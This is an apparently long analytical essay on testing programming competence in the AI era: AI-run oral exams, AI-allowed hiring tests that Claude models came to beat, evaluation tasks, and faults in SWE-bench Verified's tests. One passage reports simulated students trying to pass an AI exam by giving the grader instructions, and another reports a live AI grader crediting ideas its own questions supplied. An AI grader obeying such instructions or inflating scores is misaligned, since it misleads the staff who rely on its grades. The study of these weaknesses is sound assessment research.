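The questions come from a list of topics, such as "error handling where the program creates new processes". A model drafts the list from the assignment, and staff remove the unsuitable topics, about 15% of the list. During the exam, ordinary software shows the examiner a few topics, and the examiner turns one into a question about particular lines of the student's program. The first question is of medium difficulty. An answer that scores at least 4 out of 5 leads to a harder question, and one that scores 2.5 or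 less leads to an easier one.

One student's program for the third exercise had to respond to signals, which are notifications that interrupt a running program and make it run a function called a handler. The student's handler was empty:

```c
void option_handler(int signum) {}
```

The program printed its messages later, from a different function. The examiner highlighted this line and asked why the student hadn't printed the messages in the handler. The student replied that doing so would make it impossible to keep track of the signals and make the code harder to maintain. The examiner gave this answer 3 out of 5. It accepted those as practical reasons, but the student had left out the standard one, which is that C's `printf` function isn't safe to call from a handler. If the signal arrives while the program is printing, a second call can corrupt the first. The student then got 4 for explaining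 what another function reset between runs, and 5 for answering a hard question about the order in which the program handled several waiting signals.

Two more agents, running on the same model, do the grading. A code reviewer receives the program but not the dialogue. A grader receives the dialogue but no code beyond the lines quoted in it, and scores the answers again. A fixed table then converts the average answer and the difficulty of the questions into a range for the oral score. This student averaged 4.0 with at least one hard question, which gives a range of 90 to 96, and the grader settled on 91. The final grade is

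$$\text{grade} = 0.75 \times \text{oral score} + 0.25 \times \text{code quality score}$$

With a code quality score of 82, the median for that exercise, the student would get 0.75 × 91 + 0.25 × 82 = 88.75, which rounds to 89. Somebody who handed in perfect code but scored 40 in the exam would get 55.

Using separate graders also makes the study more informative. A single grader with access to everything might score a weak explanation generously because the code was good, and the two scores would then agree because of the grader's leniency.

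### The five criteria

Sarne and colleagues set five criteria for success before extracting any exam data for analysis. The first three in the table use the third exercise, with 214 to 216 students, and the other two use the exercises that also had automatic tests. The correlations are Spearman's ρ, which depends only on how the students rank.

| What the researchers expected | Requirement | Result (95% range) | Met? |
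|---|---|---|---|
| Oral scores don't just repeat code quality | Range for the correlation stays below 0.30 | −0.073 (−0.205 to 0.063) | Yes |
| Oral scores go with students' grade averages | Range for the correlation stays above 0.10 | 0.419 (0.294 to 0.523) | Yes |
| The correlation with grade average is the larger one | Range for the difference stays above zero | 0.489 (0.312 to 0.662) | Yes |
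| Automatic tests barely separate students | Median of 90 or more, middle half within 15 points | Median 100, middle half within 2 points | Yes |
| Students who expect automatic grading do better on the tests | Higher median than students who expect the AI exam | Both medians 100 | No |

The last criterion failed because the tests were too easy to show a difference. At least half of the students in every group got full marks, so students who had tailored their code to the tests couldn't score visibly higher than those who hadn't. On the second exercise, 99.4% of the students who took the oral exam had scored 90 or more on the automatic tests, but their oral scores ranged from 15 to 93.

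The average of a student's two oral scores correlated at 0.468 with their grade average. Sarne and colleagues compared this with grades in three semester-long courses built on programming assignments, which correlated at between 0.33 and 0.53 with the rest of the student's average. So 32 minutes of questioning predicted a student's general standing about as well as a whole course did, though the ranges are too wide to rank the two.

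### What a high oral score could mean

These results look like convergent and discriminant evidence, but the discriminant half is weak by itself because random exam scores would also be uncorrelated with code quality. The main evidence that the exam measures something real is therefore its correlation with grade average, which covers all the student's other courses.

Students with high averages tend to do well in most exams, whether because they are able, work hard or write fluently. Fluency may have helped here, since students who typed more on the third exercise got higher oral scores (a correlation of 0.373). Holding length constant lowered the correlation between oral score and grade average from 0.415 to 0.349, so length explains only part of that correlation. On the first exercise the correlation fell to 0.222, with a range that just includes zero. Longer answers may also have scored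 higher because they were better.

The marking scheme is another possible reason. To get 5 out of 5, a student must explain the code in terms of how operating systems work. The student with the empty handler gave sensible reasons for the design but lost points for leaving out a fact that the course presumably taught. A student who has revised the theory will do better on such questions whatever the program looks like, and probably also has a higher grade average. Scores from a supervised programming exam would be a better comparison than grade averages. If the exam scores agreed with the oral scores even among students with similar averages, general ability would be a less likely explanation.

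The lack of correlation with code quality is also weaker evidence than it seems, because measurement error and a narrow spread of scores both push correlations towards zero. The code quality scores had a small spread, especially on the second exercise, where their standard deviation was under 5 points. On the third exercise, the code reviewer wrongly deducted points from 148 of 216 students for a fault in a file that staff had supplied. The course later gave each of them 7 points back. With the corrected scores, the correlation between oral score and code quality is 0.002, with a range of −0.128 to 0.135, so the criterion is still met.

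A rough calculation shows how much error could hide. A student's oral scores on two exercises had a correlation of only 0.313, and the corrected code quality scores one of 0.277. Treating these as the reliability of each score, the correlation we would expect to observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{0.313 \times 0.277} \approx 0.29 \times r_{\text{true}}$$

Even if writing good code and explaining it were the same skill, the observed correlation would be only about 0.29. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.15, and the researchers would still have counted their criterion as met. These figures would be too low if two scores for the same program are more closely related than scores for different programs, which may be the case. The best estimate is still that the two skills are unrelated, but the data are compatible with a moderate relationship.

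Sarne and colleagues suggest students' use of AI as one possible reason that code quality stopped reflecting ability, but they say that their data don't test this. Nobody gave the same exam to students who wrote their programs without AI, so there is no baseline.

No human examiner independently scored the same students either. Teaching assistants read some of the dialogues and thought the scores were sound, but they had no marking scheme or measure of how far they agreed. Five students appealed against their oral scores, and the teaching assistants upheld all five appeals. These appeals covered about 1% of the exams that produced a grade, but students are unlikely to appeal against a score that is too high.

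### Explaining is not writing

The Bar-Ilan system tests whether students understand the code they submitted. As with the AP exam's questions about pupils' own programs, a good answer doesn't show that the student could have written the code. Lister and his collaborators suspected that students can trace and explain code before they can write it, and *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (2021), which proposed using software to generate questions about students' own code, cites research consistent with this. If they are right, many students will at some point be able to pass an exam on a program they couldn't have written.

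At Bar-Ilan the code also stays on the screen, so a student who reads code well might do respectably on a program they had never seen. A language model could too, and its explanations may not match how it produced the code. The examiner separately rates whether the student talks like the program's author, but this rating goes to staff and doesn't affect the grade. One student, whose code looked strongly machine-generated, explained it well enough to score 92. Another got an oral score of 69 despite wrongly claiming that a loop would continue after a `break` statement, then asking for a different question and saying they hadn't written that line.

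Whether 69 is too high depends on what it will be used to decide. If graduates will mostly supervise code that models write, the course may want to certify that they understand most of a program, and 69 could be about right for a student who missed one question in three. If the next course assumes that students can write such programs themselves, even the 92 is only indirect evidence that they can. An examiner could get better evidence by asking the student to change the program on the spot, without the model.

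The pass-rate calculation still lacks an estimate of how often a student who doesn't understand the code would do well anyway. Sarne and colleagues argue that preparing with a chatbot is a form of study, and that a memorised explanation won't cover questions about what would happen if an input changed. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. One test would be to give volunteers a program written by a model and an hour to prepare with a chatbot, examine them on it, and then see whether they can use the same ideas in a new program.

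### How much one exam can settle

The grader was very consistent. When Sarne and colleagues had it rescore 50 old dialogues five times each, the five scores fell within 5 points of one another for 44 of the dialogues. So inconsistent grading can't be the main reason that students' scores on their two exams had a correlation of only 0.313. The two exams had different questions and exercises, and some students did better on one exam than on the other, as pupils did in Shavelson and colleagues' science tests.

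By the formula used for those tests, a student would need about nine such exams, or nearly two and a half hours of questioning, for a reliability of 0.80. Human examiners don't seem to do better. In the course with 628 students, the correlation between the two staff-run exams was 0.34, although those lasted only five minutes each. Extra exams are cheap with an automated examiner. The model cost at most $1.37 per sitting, so nine would cost about $12 per student.

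Staff time is the larger expense. Running the Bar-Ilan exams took about 40 hours of a teaching assistant's time, and checking topics and sampling the recordings took roughly 15 more. Building the system took another 80. Human examiners would have needed about 146 hours for the questioning alone, so the system can't have saved much time in its first semester unless we also count the grading and written feedback. It would in later semesters, since most of the work doesn't grow with the number of students.

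Retakes make the grades harder to interpret. Students could ask to retake an exam, staff granted the requests, and the last score counted. Scores rose by a median of 11 points. Some students had probably learned more by then, but when scores vary this much from one exam to the next, students who retake after a bad result will tend to improve even if they have learned nothing. Only 54 of the 247 students retook an exam, and an unlucky student who didn't ask kept the low score.

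### Other automated examiners

Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) replaced the final exam of a New York University course on managing AI products with a spoken one, which they describe in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*. The voice examiner questioned 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026, first about their own project and then about a case from the course. It worked from a summary of the project and couldn't refer to particular lines or slides.

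Three language models from different companies graded each transcript, read one another's scores and reasons, and then revised their own. All three gave the same score on 29% of the ratings in the first group and 49% in the second before the exchange, and on 74% and 86% after it. The later figures aren't a good measure of accuracy, because the models were no longer judging independently. In the first group, Google's Gemini initially gave scores 3.3 points out of 20 higher than Claude's, and its scores remained higher after the exchange.

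The instructor and a teaching assistant also graded the first 36 exams. The instructor's grades were closest to Gemini's, but the instructor accepted most of the stricter scores after reading the evidence behind them. Ipeirotis and Rizakos call this an informal check. It can't show which grades were right, since the instructor changed position only after seeing the models' arguments.

In a trial of typed exams at the University of Illinois, Challen and Zilles (2026, *Scalable Conversational Assessment*) found that the live grader often gave students credit for ideas that the examiner's follow-up questions had supplied. Eleven students on an AI literacy course made 41 attempts, none of which counted towards a grade. The questions covered ideas such as the Turing test, not code. When another model graded the finished transcripts, it gave the same grade as the live grader in only 35% of cases.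 The live grader had given the top grade to 20 of 40 attempts, and the second grader gave it to 2. Regrading with the original model produced much the same disagreement, so the cause was the live grading and not the choice of model.

The two researchers also graded ten transcripts and agreed exactly on six. The sample is small, but human graders are a poor standard elsewhere too. Challen and Zilles cite a study in which 28 people graded introductory programming assignments with the same marking scheme and hardly agreed.

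They also tested whether someone who knew nothing could pass, which the Bar-Ilan study didn't do. Before any real student took the exam, they had language models play different kinds of students. A model playing an ignorant student may use knowledge from its training, so they examined these simulated students on an invented scientific method that no model could have read about. Six of them knew nothing and tried to pass by bluffing, extracting answers or giving the grader instructions, and all six got the lowest grade. But the researchers later added one that knew everything and volunteered nothing, and it got the top grade even though the rules allowed at most the second-highest. Simulated students may not behave like real ones, so they are more useful for finding faults than for estimating how often a real student would pass undeservedly.

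| Format | Students | Length of one exam | Main running cost | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff-run oral exams | 628 | 5 minutes | About 180 staff hours for two exams each | Correlation of 0.34 between a student's two exams |
| Utah State code reviews | 96 | 15 minutes | 24 staff hours per assignment | Not measured |
| Bar-Ilan typed exam | 247 | 16 minutes | At most $1.37 per sitting, plus staff time | Correlation of 0.313 between a student's two exams |
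| New York voice exam | 36 and 37 | 22 and 30 minutes on average | $0.29 and $0.96 for grading, plus a $99 monthly subscription | Three AI graders matched on 29% and 49% of ratings before conferring |
| Illinois typed exam | 11 | About 20 to 30 minutes | About $0.27 | Live and later AI grades matched in 35% of cases |

The agreement figures measure different things, so we can't use them to rank the formats. Two graders can agree perfectly about one conversation even if a second conversation with the same student would have gone quite differently.

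### Fairness

Live questioning can lower a student's score for reasons unrelated to programming, such as nerves, a stutter or working in a second language. In the first semester, 31% of the New York AI examiner's questioning turns contained several questions at once, and students complained that its voice, cloned from a professor's conference talk, sounded aggressive. It also interrupted when students paused to think. Of those who answered a survey, 83% found the exam more stressful than a written one, and only 33% thought the examiner fair. After Ipeirotis and Rizakos changed the voice and cut the multiple questions to 11% of turns, 63% of respondents found the exam more stressful and 56% thought the examiner fair. Some students with anxiety found the AI less stressful than other exams, while one international student reported knowing the material but struggling to express it in English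 under pressure.

Students also feel stress with human examiners, but it doesn't always dominate. *Oral Exams in Shift to Remote Learning* (Sabin, Jin and Smith, 2021) found that students examined by humans in three introductory computing courses reported more enjoyment, hope, pride and relief than anger, anxiety or hopelessness. *Oral Proficiency Exams in High Enrollment Computer Sciences Courses* (Reckinger and Reckinger, 2021) describes oral exams in much larger courses. According to Challen and Zilles, related work found that stress fell after students' first oral exam, so a practice exam that doesn't count might help.

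Typing avoids problems with accents and gives students time to revise an answer, but it may disadvantage slow typists. At Bar-Ilan, time ran out before the last answer in 47 of the 461 exams that the researchers analysed, usually while the student was still typing. Students there could choose between Hebrew and English. On the third exercise, the 20 who chose English had a median oral score of 82, against 88 for those who chose Hebrew. The English group also had lower grade averages, and after allowing for that, the difference in oral scores was no longer detectable. With only 20 students, the analysis could easily miss a real disadvantage.

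The New York students took their exam at home, where a second AI system could give them answers through an earpiece. They had to record themselves, but Ipeirotis and Rizakos accept that neither the video nor the transcript would reliably reveal such help. Bar-Ilan's locked computers and cameras made cheating this way harder, although the instructor reviewed only about five minutes of each hour of recording. The Illinois researchers ended their trial with a supervised session on locked-down university computers, and suggest that only exams taken under human supervision on such computers should count towards a grade.

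## Tasks set with AI allowed

Supervised exams and questioning on submitted code both test what people can do without a model's help. Some employers doubt that this is still worth testing, because many programmers now do their jobs with a model. The dispute is over whether a programming test should measure what someone can do with AI or what they can do alone.

### Which skill to certify

The case for letting people use AI in tests is based on what the job now requires. *Hunger beats tenure* (Rieseberg, 2026) describes why Rieseberg, a hiring manager at Anthropic, gave up coding interviews. Small exercises used to be a weak but useful predictor of who would do well on Rieseberg's teams. Claude now does them well, and Rieseberg has seen fairly new engineers achieve more than colleagues who are probably better coders. On this view, asking a candidate to write a small web component is as pointless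 as a quiz on assembly, a language few programmers still write by hand.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Hiring managers there increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement over technical expertise and implementation. For an employer like this, an unaided exam on short functions suffers from construct underrepresentation, because it leaves out most of the autonomy and judgement the job requires. Dawson, in *Assessment design for a time of AI*, recommends "future-authentic" assessment, which represents the likely future of a discipline as well as its current practice.

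The argument for certifying unaided skill first is that somebody has to notice when the model is wrong. Programmers rarely check the assembly a compiler produces, because compilers are predictable. But a function written by a model may fail only on unusual inputs, as the highest-temperature example did, and a reviewer has to follow the code to notice. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people who learned with an assistant fell furthest behind on debugging, which is a large part of checking a model's code.

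Dawson also proposes "reverse scaffolding". Ordinary scaffolding supports learners while they develop a skill, and teachers remove it later. In reverse scaffolding, students may use AI only for skills they have already mastered. In programming, a student might first show under supervision that they can write loops. In the next course, a model could write the loops while the student works out alone how to divide a booking system into functions. Once the student has shown they can do that too, the model could help with it in later projects. Dawson adds that universities can't replace all their tests of a subject with tests of using or criticising AI.

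The proposal fits the validity argument well, because each task with AI allowed builds on an earlier result that the university can trust. But it doesn't determine which skills belong on the list. If graduates never needed to write loops, and could judge them without having written one, certifying that skill first would waste time.

The dispute therefore depends partly on whether people who program badly on their own can still get good results from a model and recognise bad ones. Rieseberg's observations can't settle this, because Rieseberg had used coding interviews until that month and most of the engineers on these teams had presumably passed one. Differences in coding skill may matter little among people who all have enough of it, but a great deal between them and people who have none.

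Anthropic has mostly tested candidates without AI, though its best-documented hiring test allows it. The company's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) tells applicants to do take-home tests and live interviews alone unless told otherwise.

### A hiring test on a simulated chip

Performance engineers make programs run faster on particular chips. In late 2023 Anthropic needed more of them and had more promising applicants than it could interview. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes the take-home test that the company introduced in early 2024 and what happened to it as models improved. Hume, who designed the test and leads a performance team at Anthropic, explicitly allowed candidates to use AI because engineers use it at work. Hume also expected a four-hour problem to be too long for a model to solve completely, so candidates would still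 have to show their own skill.

Candidates must speed up a slow program for an imaginary chip simulated in Python. Mintlify's *original performance takehome*, an unofficial guide, describes the task as a parallel tree traversal with hashing. The program follows many paths through a branching structure and scrambles numbers by a fixed rule along the way. The score is the number of clock cycles, the chip's basic time steps, the program takes to finish. Lower scores are better, and the answers must stay correct.

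Most of the speed comes from having the chip do several things at once. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a program has to load 64 numbers, change each one and store the results. If each step takes a cycle and the program handles one number at a time, it needs 3 × 64 = 192 cycles. If each instruction handles eight numbers, there are eight groups and the program needs 3 × 8 = 24 cycles. If the chip also loads one group while it changes the previous group and stores the one before that, the program finishes in 10 cycles, eight to start the groups and two more to complete the last one. In the real task, memory limits and dependencies between steps make this much harder.

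Cycle counts can also separate people who would all pass under pass-or-fail grading. Nearly everyone got full marks on Carnegie Mellon's PageRank assignment. Hume wanted a problem deep enough that even strong candidates wouldn't finish everything, and avoided problems that depend on a single insight because luck would then matter too much.

About 1,000 candidates took the test over a year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its performance team. One early candidate scored far above the rest and, soon after starting work, found a way round a compiler fault that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from university, with little on their CVs but good test scores. These cases are encouraging, but Hume gives no figure for how well scores predicted performance at work. Anthropic also can't know how the candidates it turned down would have done.

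### How Claude caught up with the applicants

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored better by handing the whole problem to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every human's four-hour result. Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and started a second version of the test there, with a two-hour limit. It put more weight on clever ideas and less on debugging and the amount of code.

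The test remained useful for several months. Claude Opus 4.5 then reached the passing score in under an hour and stopped where most people do, at what looked like a limit set by memory speed. When Hume told the model what cycle count was possible, it found a way past the limit. After two hours it had matched the best human result, which came from someone who had relied heavily on Claude 4. A candidate who delegated the task might not have known to give that hint, so this run alone doesn't show what pure delegation would achieve. But Opus 4.5 also beat the human results within two hours in an Anthropic test harness that gives a model more computation to spend on a problem.

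| Program | Time | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program, two-hour version | | 18,532 |
| Claude Opus 4, in the harness | Many hours | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary session | About 2 hours | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, in the harness | 2 hours | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, in the harness | 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, in an improved harness | Many hours | 1,363 |

The best human program written within two hours took about 1,790 cycles, roughly ten times faster than the starting program. When Hume published the account in January 2026, the fastest human program written without a time limit was still well ahead of Claude's best. The figure for the starting program comes from Mintlify, and the others come from Hume.

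With AI allowed, nobody who used Claude was cheating, but the scores had still stopped showing which candidates were good. Suppose each of five imaginary candidates submits either their own program or the model's, whichever is faster:

| Candidate | Cycles alone | With a model that reaches 2,600 | With a model that reaches 1,790 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5,000 | 2,600 | 1,790 |
| Bo | 3,500 | 2,600 | 1,790 |
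| Chris | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1,790 |
| Dina | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,790 |
| Eli | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,790 |

With the weaker model, the scores no longer separate Ana from Bo, but the best candidates stay in order, which is roughly what Hume saw with Opus 4. With the stronger model, all five get the same score. Real candidates can also improve on the model's program, and a test with AI allowed works only if good candidates do so within the time limit.

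Some of Hume's colleagues suggested asking candidates to beat Claude by a wide margin. But people typically spend half of the two hours reading the problem, and Claude makes a lot of progress in that time. Hume feared that candidates would always be trying to understand what Claude had just done, and that their best strategy might be to watch. Others suggested banning AI. Hume rejected this partly because a ban would be hard to enforce. He also thought that since people still do important work at Anthropic with AI at hand, a test should show who does it well.

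Allowing AI makes one part of the validity argument easier to check. An employer doesn't have to guess who used a model, and can run Woodworth and colleagues' check by giving the task to the current model and scoring the result. The employer has to repeat this whenever a better model comes out, and let the model work for as long as a determined candidate would.

### Realistic problems and strange ones

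Hume's first replacement came from one of the trickier optimisations that Hume had done at Anthropic. The program had to transpose data (turn rows into columns) without causing bank conflicts. A chip keeps data in several banks of memory, and if each bank can handle only one request at a time, requests to the same bank have to queue.

Claude Opus 4.5 avoided the difficulty by rearranging the whole computation so that the data no longer needed transposing. Hume hadn't thought of this (it wouldn't have worked in the original case) and changed the problem to rule it out. Claude then seemed stuck, but with a longer thinking budget it solved the new version too.

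Hume's explanation is that engineers on many kinds of chip have struggled with the same difficulty, so Claude's training data contained plenty of relevant experience. This affects the test in a similar way to contamination, because an applicant who has to work out the method is competing with a model that has learned from many people who already did. It isn't quite contamination, since nobody suggests that the exact problem and its answer were in the data. The explanation is plausible but untested. Testing it would require problems of equal difficulty that differ in how much people have written about them.

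For the next attempt, Hume turned to Zachtronics, a maker of puzzle games in which players program tiny, awkward machines. In one game, *Shenzhen I/O*, each chip holds about ten instructions and can store only one or two numbers. A program that has to treat every second input differently would normally keep a count, but here there may be nowhere to store it. The player can instead write the steps for odd-numbered inputs followed by the steps for even-numbered ones, so that the program's current position shows which kind comes next.

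The new test consists of several puzzles on a machine of this kind, which candidates try to solve in as few instructions as possible. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle that Hume tried on it. Hume added more, and colleagues checked that people who knew the puzzles less well could still beat Claude. Candidates get no tools for watching their program run, but they can add print statements or have a model write a debugger. The test partly measures how they decide how much effort to put into such tools. Because the puzzles are independent, Hume expects a candidate's score to depend less on luck than in the original test, which fits what Shavelson and colleagues found about adding tasks.

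Hume regrets the loss of realism but thinks it "may be a luxury we no longer have". The reasoning seems right for a two-hour test, because a short problem that closely resembles ordinary work is likely to resemble many published problems too, which makes it easier for a model. Hume says performance engineers at Anthropic now spend their time on difficult debugging, system design, performance analysis, checking that systems are correct, and simplifying Claude's code. People still contribute a lot to this work, but it needs more time and shared background than an applicant has.

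The puzzles avoid the problem by leaving out most of that work. Someone who can fit a program into eight instructions may be poor at finding a fault in a system that a hundred people built. The strange format could also give an irrelevant advantage to candidates who have practised by playing these games, just as Messick's musician benefits from already knowing the sight-reading piece. Hume defends the puzzles as simulations of novel work, which would make them relevant if models take over only the familiar parts of an engineer's job. This defence requires extrapolating from skill at one kind of novel work to skill at another, and Hume offers little evidence for doing so.

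The other evidence that the new test works is also informal. Hume reports that scores "correlate well with the caliber of candidates' past work", but doesn't say how many candidates this covers, how strong the correlation is, who judged the past work, or whether the judges had seen the scores. One of Hume's most capable colleagues scored higher than any candidate so far. Both observations are convergent evidence that the test works, but a test of general puzzle-solving ability might produce them too.

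### Whether later models have caught up

There seems to be no published report of a model beating the replacement test, which Anthropic keeps private. The available evidence is from similar problems and suggests that results from January 2026 may no longer hold.

Anthropic released the original test publicly in January 2026. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* describes an unofficial leaderboard for it that includes some model results for comparison. Claude Fable 5 reached 999 cycles in four hours, far below the 1,363 that Opus 4.5 reached after many hours. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1,378 in three hours. These are single runs, and people have been able to publish their solutions since January, so newer models may have trained on some of them.

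Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) is closer to the replacement, because TIS-100 is itself a Zachtronics game. Players program up to twelve processors, each with room for 15 lines of code. In autumn 2026 Wincon gave 16 models the manual and one attempt at each of 55 puzzles, with 10 to 45 minutes per puzzle. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved all 55.

Solving a puzzle is easier than finding an excellent solution, and Anthropic's test rewards excellent ones. TIS-100 counts the cycles, instructions and processors each solution uses. On 18 of the puzzles, at least one model found a solution that no earlier one on the players' public leaderboard tied or beat on all three counts. Models can't have memorised those solutions from the leaderboard, although players have discussed the game's tricks for a decade. On average, the two best models were still some way behind the players' records,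 scoring about 78 on a scale where 100 means matching them.

That is a much higher standard than an applicant could reach in a couple of hours, so current models may well beat most applicants at Anthropic's puzzles too. The company could test this in an afternoon, and without the result, candidates' scores from the last few months are hard to interpret.

### Evaluating flawed solutions at Purdue

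Another way to test people with AI is to give them a model's answer and ask what is wrong with it, which is closer to the checking that Hume's colleagues do. In *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?*, Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas (2026) describe trying this in an algorithms course at Purdue University in spring 2025, with 220 students in the final analysis.

Each of the six homework assignments had four exercises. All students solved the same first three, worth 90 points in total. The fourth was harder and worth 10 points. For it, the researchers chose problems that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, consistently got wrong. In the first three assignments, Group A had ChatGPT answer the fourth exercise and then evaluated its solution, while Group B solved the exercise directly. The groups swapped tasks for the other three assignments. This crossover design lets the researchers compare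 the two tasks within the same students as well as between groups. They randomly assigned whole study groups to A or B, so that friends who worked together would have the same task.

One exercise was to find the longest possible amusement park ride that could be built from a set of parts. Each part is a string of pluses and minuses, where a plus climbs a foot and a minus drops a foot. The ride has to start and end at ground level and never go below it. With the made-up parts `++`, `--+++` and `---`, the longest ride uses all three in that order. Starting with either of the others would take it underground.

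A correct algorithm sorts the parts by how far each one dips, then fills in a table with one dimension for the parts considered so far and one for the height of the ride. ChatGPT didn't sort the parts, and often used a table with only one dimension. Students who solved the exercise had to give an algorithm, a proof that it works and an analysis of its running time. Those who evaluated ChatGPT's answer had to say whether the algorithm and proof were right, point to any error and argue whether it was minor or serious, but they didn't have to correct it.

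Students scored higher when they evaluated than when they solved, in five of the six assignments:

| Topic | Evaluated by | Average for evaluating (of 10) | Average for solving (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Group A | 5.41 | 6.23 |
| Divide and conquer | Group A | 6.38 | 5.95 |
| Dynamic programming | Group A | 6.11 | 5.36 |
| Graph problems | Group B | 6.41 | 2.99 |
| Network flow | Group B | 7.21 | 3.90 |
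| Reductions | Group B | 6.54 | 5.55 |

Students in Group A scored an average of 18 percentage points higher on the exercises they evaluated than on those they solved, and students in Group B scored 9 points higher. Graders used different criteria for the two tasks, so these figures can't show that students were better at evaluating. Marks may have been easier to get on the evaluation task, especially for the hard topics in the second half, where a student who can't find an algorithm may still be able to explain why ChatGPT's fails.

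Groups A and B did not differ detectably on the supervised exams. Group A averaged 60.7 out of 101 on the midterm and Group B 61.8. On the final, the averages were 58.2 and 59.1 out of 113. Each exam also had a question that required the same ideas as an earlier homework exercise. The midterm question was so hard that more than half the students got zero, so its results provide very little evidence. On the final exam question, students who had evaluated the earlier exercise averaged 5.4 out of 15, and those who had solved it averaged 5.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

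These results measure learning, and they suggest that swapping one hard exercise per assignment for an evaluation task had no large effect, good or bad, on what students could later do alone. This evidence is limited because three-quarters of the exercises were identical for everyone. By the final exam, every student had also done three assignments each way, so overall scores on that exam mainly compare the effects of task order. Dickey and colleagues say their results don't prove the two activities equivalent.

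Little follows about whether an evaluation task is a good measure of competence. For that, we'd want to know whether the students who evaluate well are the ones who can program or design algorithms well, and the comparison of group averages doesn't address this. The published standard deviations do allow a rough estimate. If $s_e$ and $s_s$ are the standard deviations of students' average scores for evaluating and solving, and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them, the correlation is

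$$r = \frac{s_e^2 + s_s^2 - s_d^2}{2\,s_e\,s_s}$$

For Group A the three values are 2.74, 2.56 and 2.5 points out of 10, which gives a correlation of about 0.56. For Group B they are 2.67, 2.45 and 2.3, which gives about 0.60. Students who were good at solving therefore tended to be good at evaluating too, which is what we would expect if judging a solution depends on being able to produce one. But this was homework, students worked in the same study groups all semester, and some may have used a chatbot for both tasks. A strong study group or a habit of skipping the hardest exercise would raise the correlation even if neither skill depended on the other.

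An evaluation task would also need some correct solutions, because rejecting good code is a mistake at work too. The researchers had picked exercises that ChatGPT failed, so a student who judged every solution "seriously flawed" would nearly always have been right. Newer models would presumably solve many of these exercises, which would make correct solutions easy to include but convincing wrong ones harder to find.

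Dickey and colleagues call for validated tests of skills such as verification and critique. A useful study would give the same students two sets of problems under supervision. They would solve the first set alone and judge a model's solutions to the second, about half of which would be correct. If hardly anyone who failed the first set did well on the second, that would support Dawson's sequence of certifying unaided skill before allowing AI. If many did, employers would have better grounds for dropping the unaided test.

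## SWE-bench and its successor

SWE-bench tests whether language models can repair real software. Each task is a fault or missing feature that someone reported in an open-source program and a programmer later resolved, so people needed the work done. The tester knows that the model wrote the code, whereas a student's authorship can be in doubt. But the tester still has to find out whether the tests distinguish correct repairs from incorrect ones, and whether the model worked out the repair or had already seen it.

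### From a bug report to a test

According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), SWE-bench came out in 2023 with tasks from 12 Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users report faults and request features in short texts called issues. To resolve an issue, a contributor submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers either merge it into the program or ask for improvements. SWE-bench uses the merged human fix, called the gold patch, as the reference solution.

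One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django checks new usernames against a pattern, and the pattern had a small hole:

```python
r'^[\w.@+-]+$'     # before the fix
r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'    # after the fix
```

The square brackets list the allowed characters. In Python, `$` matches at the end of a text and also just before a final line break, so Django would accept "alice" followed by a line break. `\Z` matches only at the very end. The gold patch replaces `$` with `\Z` in two places.

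The model gets the issue and the project's code from before the fix, but not the gold patch or the tests, and has to write its own change. Software then applies the change and runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone (here it might check that Django rejects a name ending in a line break). The other set passed before and should still pass, to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

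Some of the original tasks were unfair because the issue was vague or the tests were too specific. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a task, and kept 500, which it released in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon quoted its scores whenever they launched a model. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The remaining failures could have been due to limits in the models or flaws in the benchmark.

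### Correct repairs that fail

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3, one of its earlier models, hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which demand details of one particular solution | 49 | 35.5% |
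| Wide tests, which check for features the issue doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |

One task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has a narrow test. Pylint can also draw diagrams of a program's classes. According to the issue, these diagrams ignore type hints, which programmers use to mark what kind of value a variable holds. For the line `def __init__(self, a: str = None)`, the diagram should show that `a` is a string.

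The human who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by name. That name doesn't appear in the issue. If a model writes an equally good helper called `read_type_hint`, the import fails before any test in the file runs, and the model gets no credit. The students in Illinois didn't have this problem, because their exercise specified the function name, `decrease_elements_by_x`.

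One task from SymPy, an algebra library, has tests that check for more than its description asks. The original pull request fixed three separate issues with one function, and the tests cover all three, but the description includes only one. Models often fixed that issue and then failed the tests for the other two.

If nobody could pass the 82 faulty tasks and the other 418 were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best model. The real maximum is higher, since a few models did pass some of the faulty tasks. The 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests are one reason for such failures. For the same reason, the audit would have missed most tests that are too lenient.

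### Patches from memory

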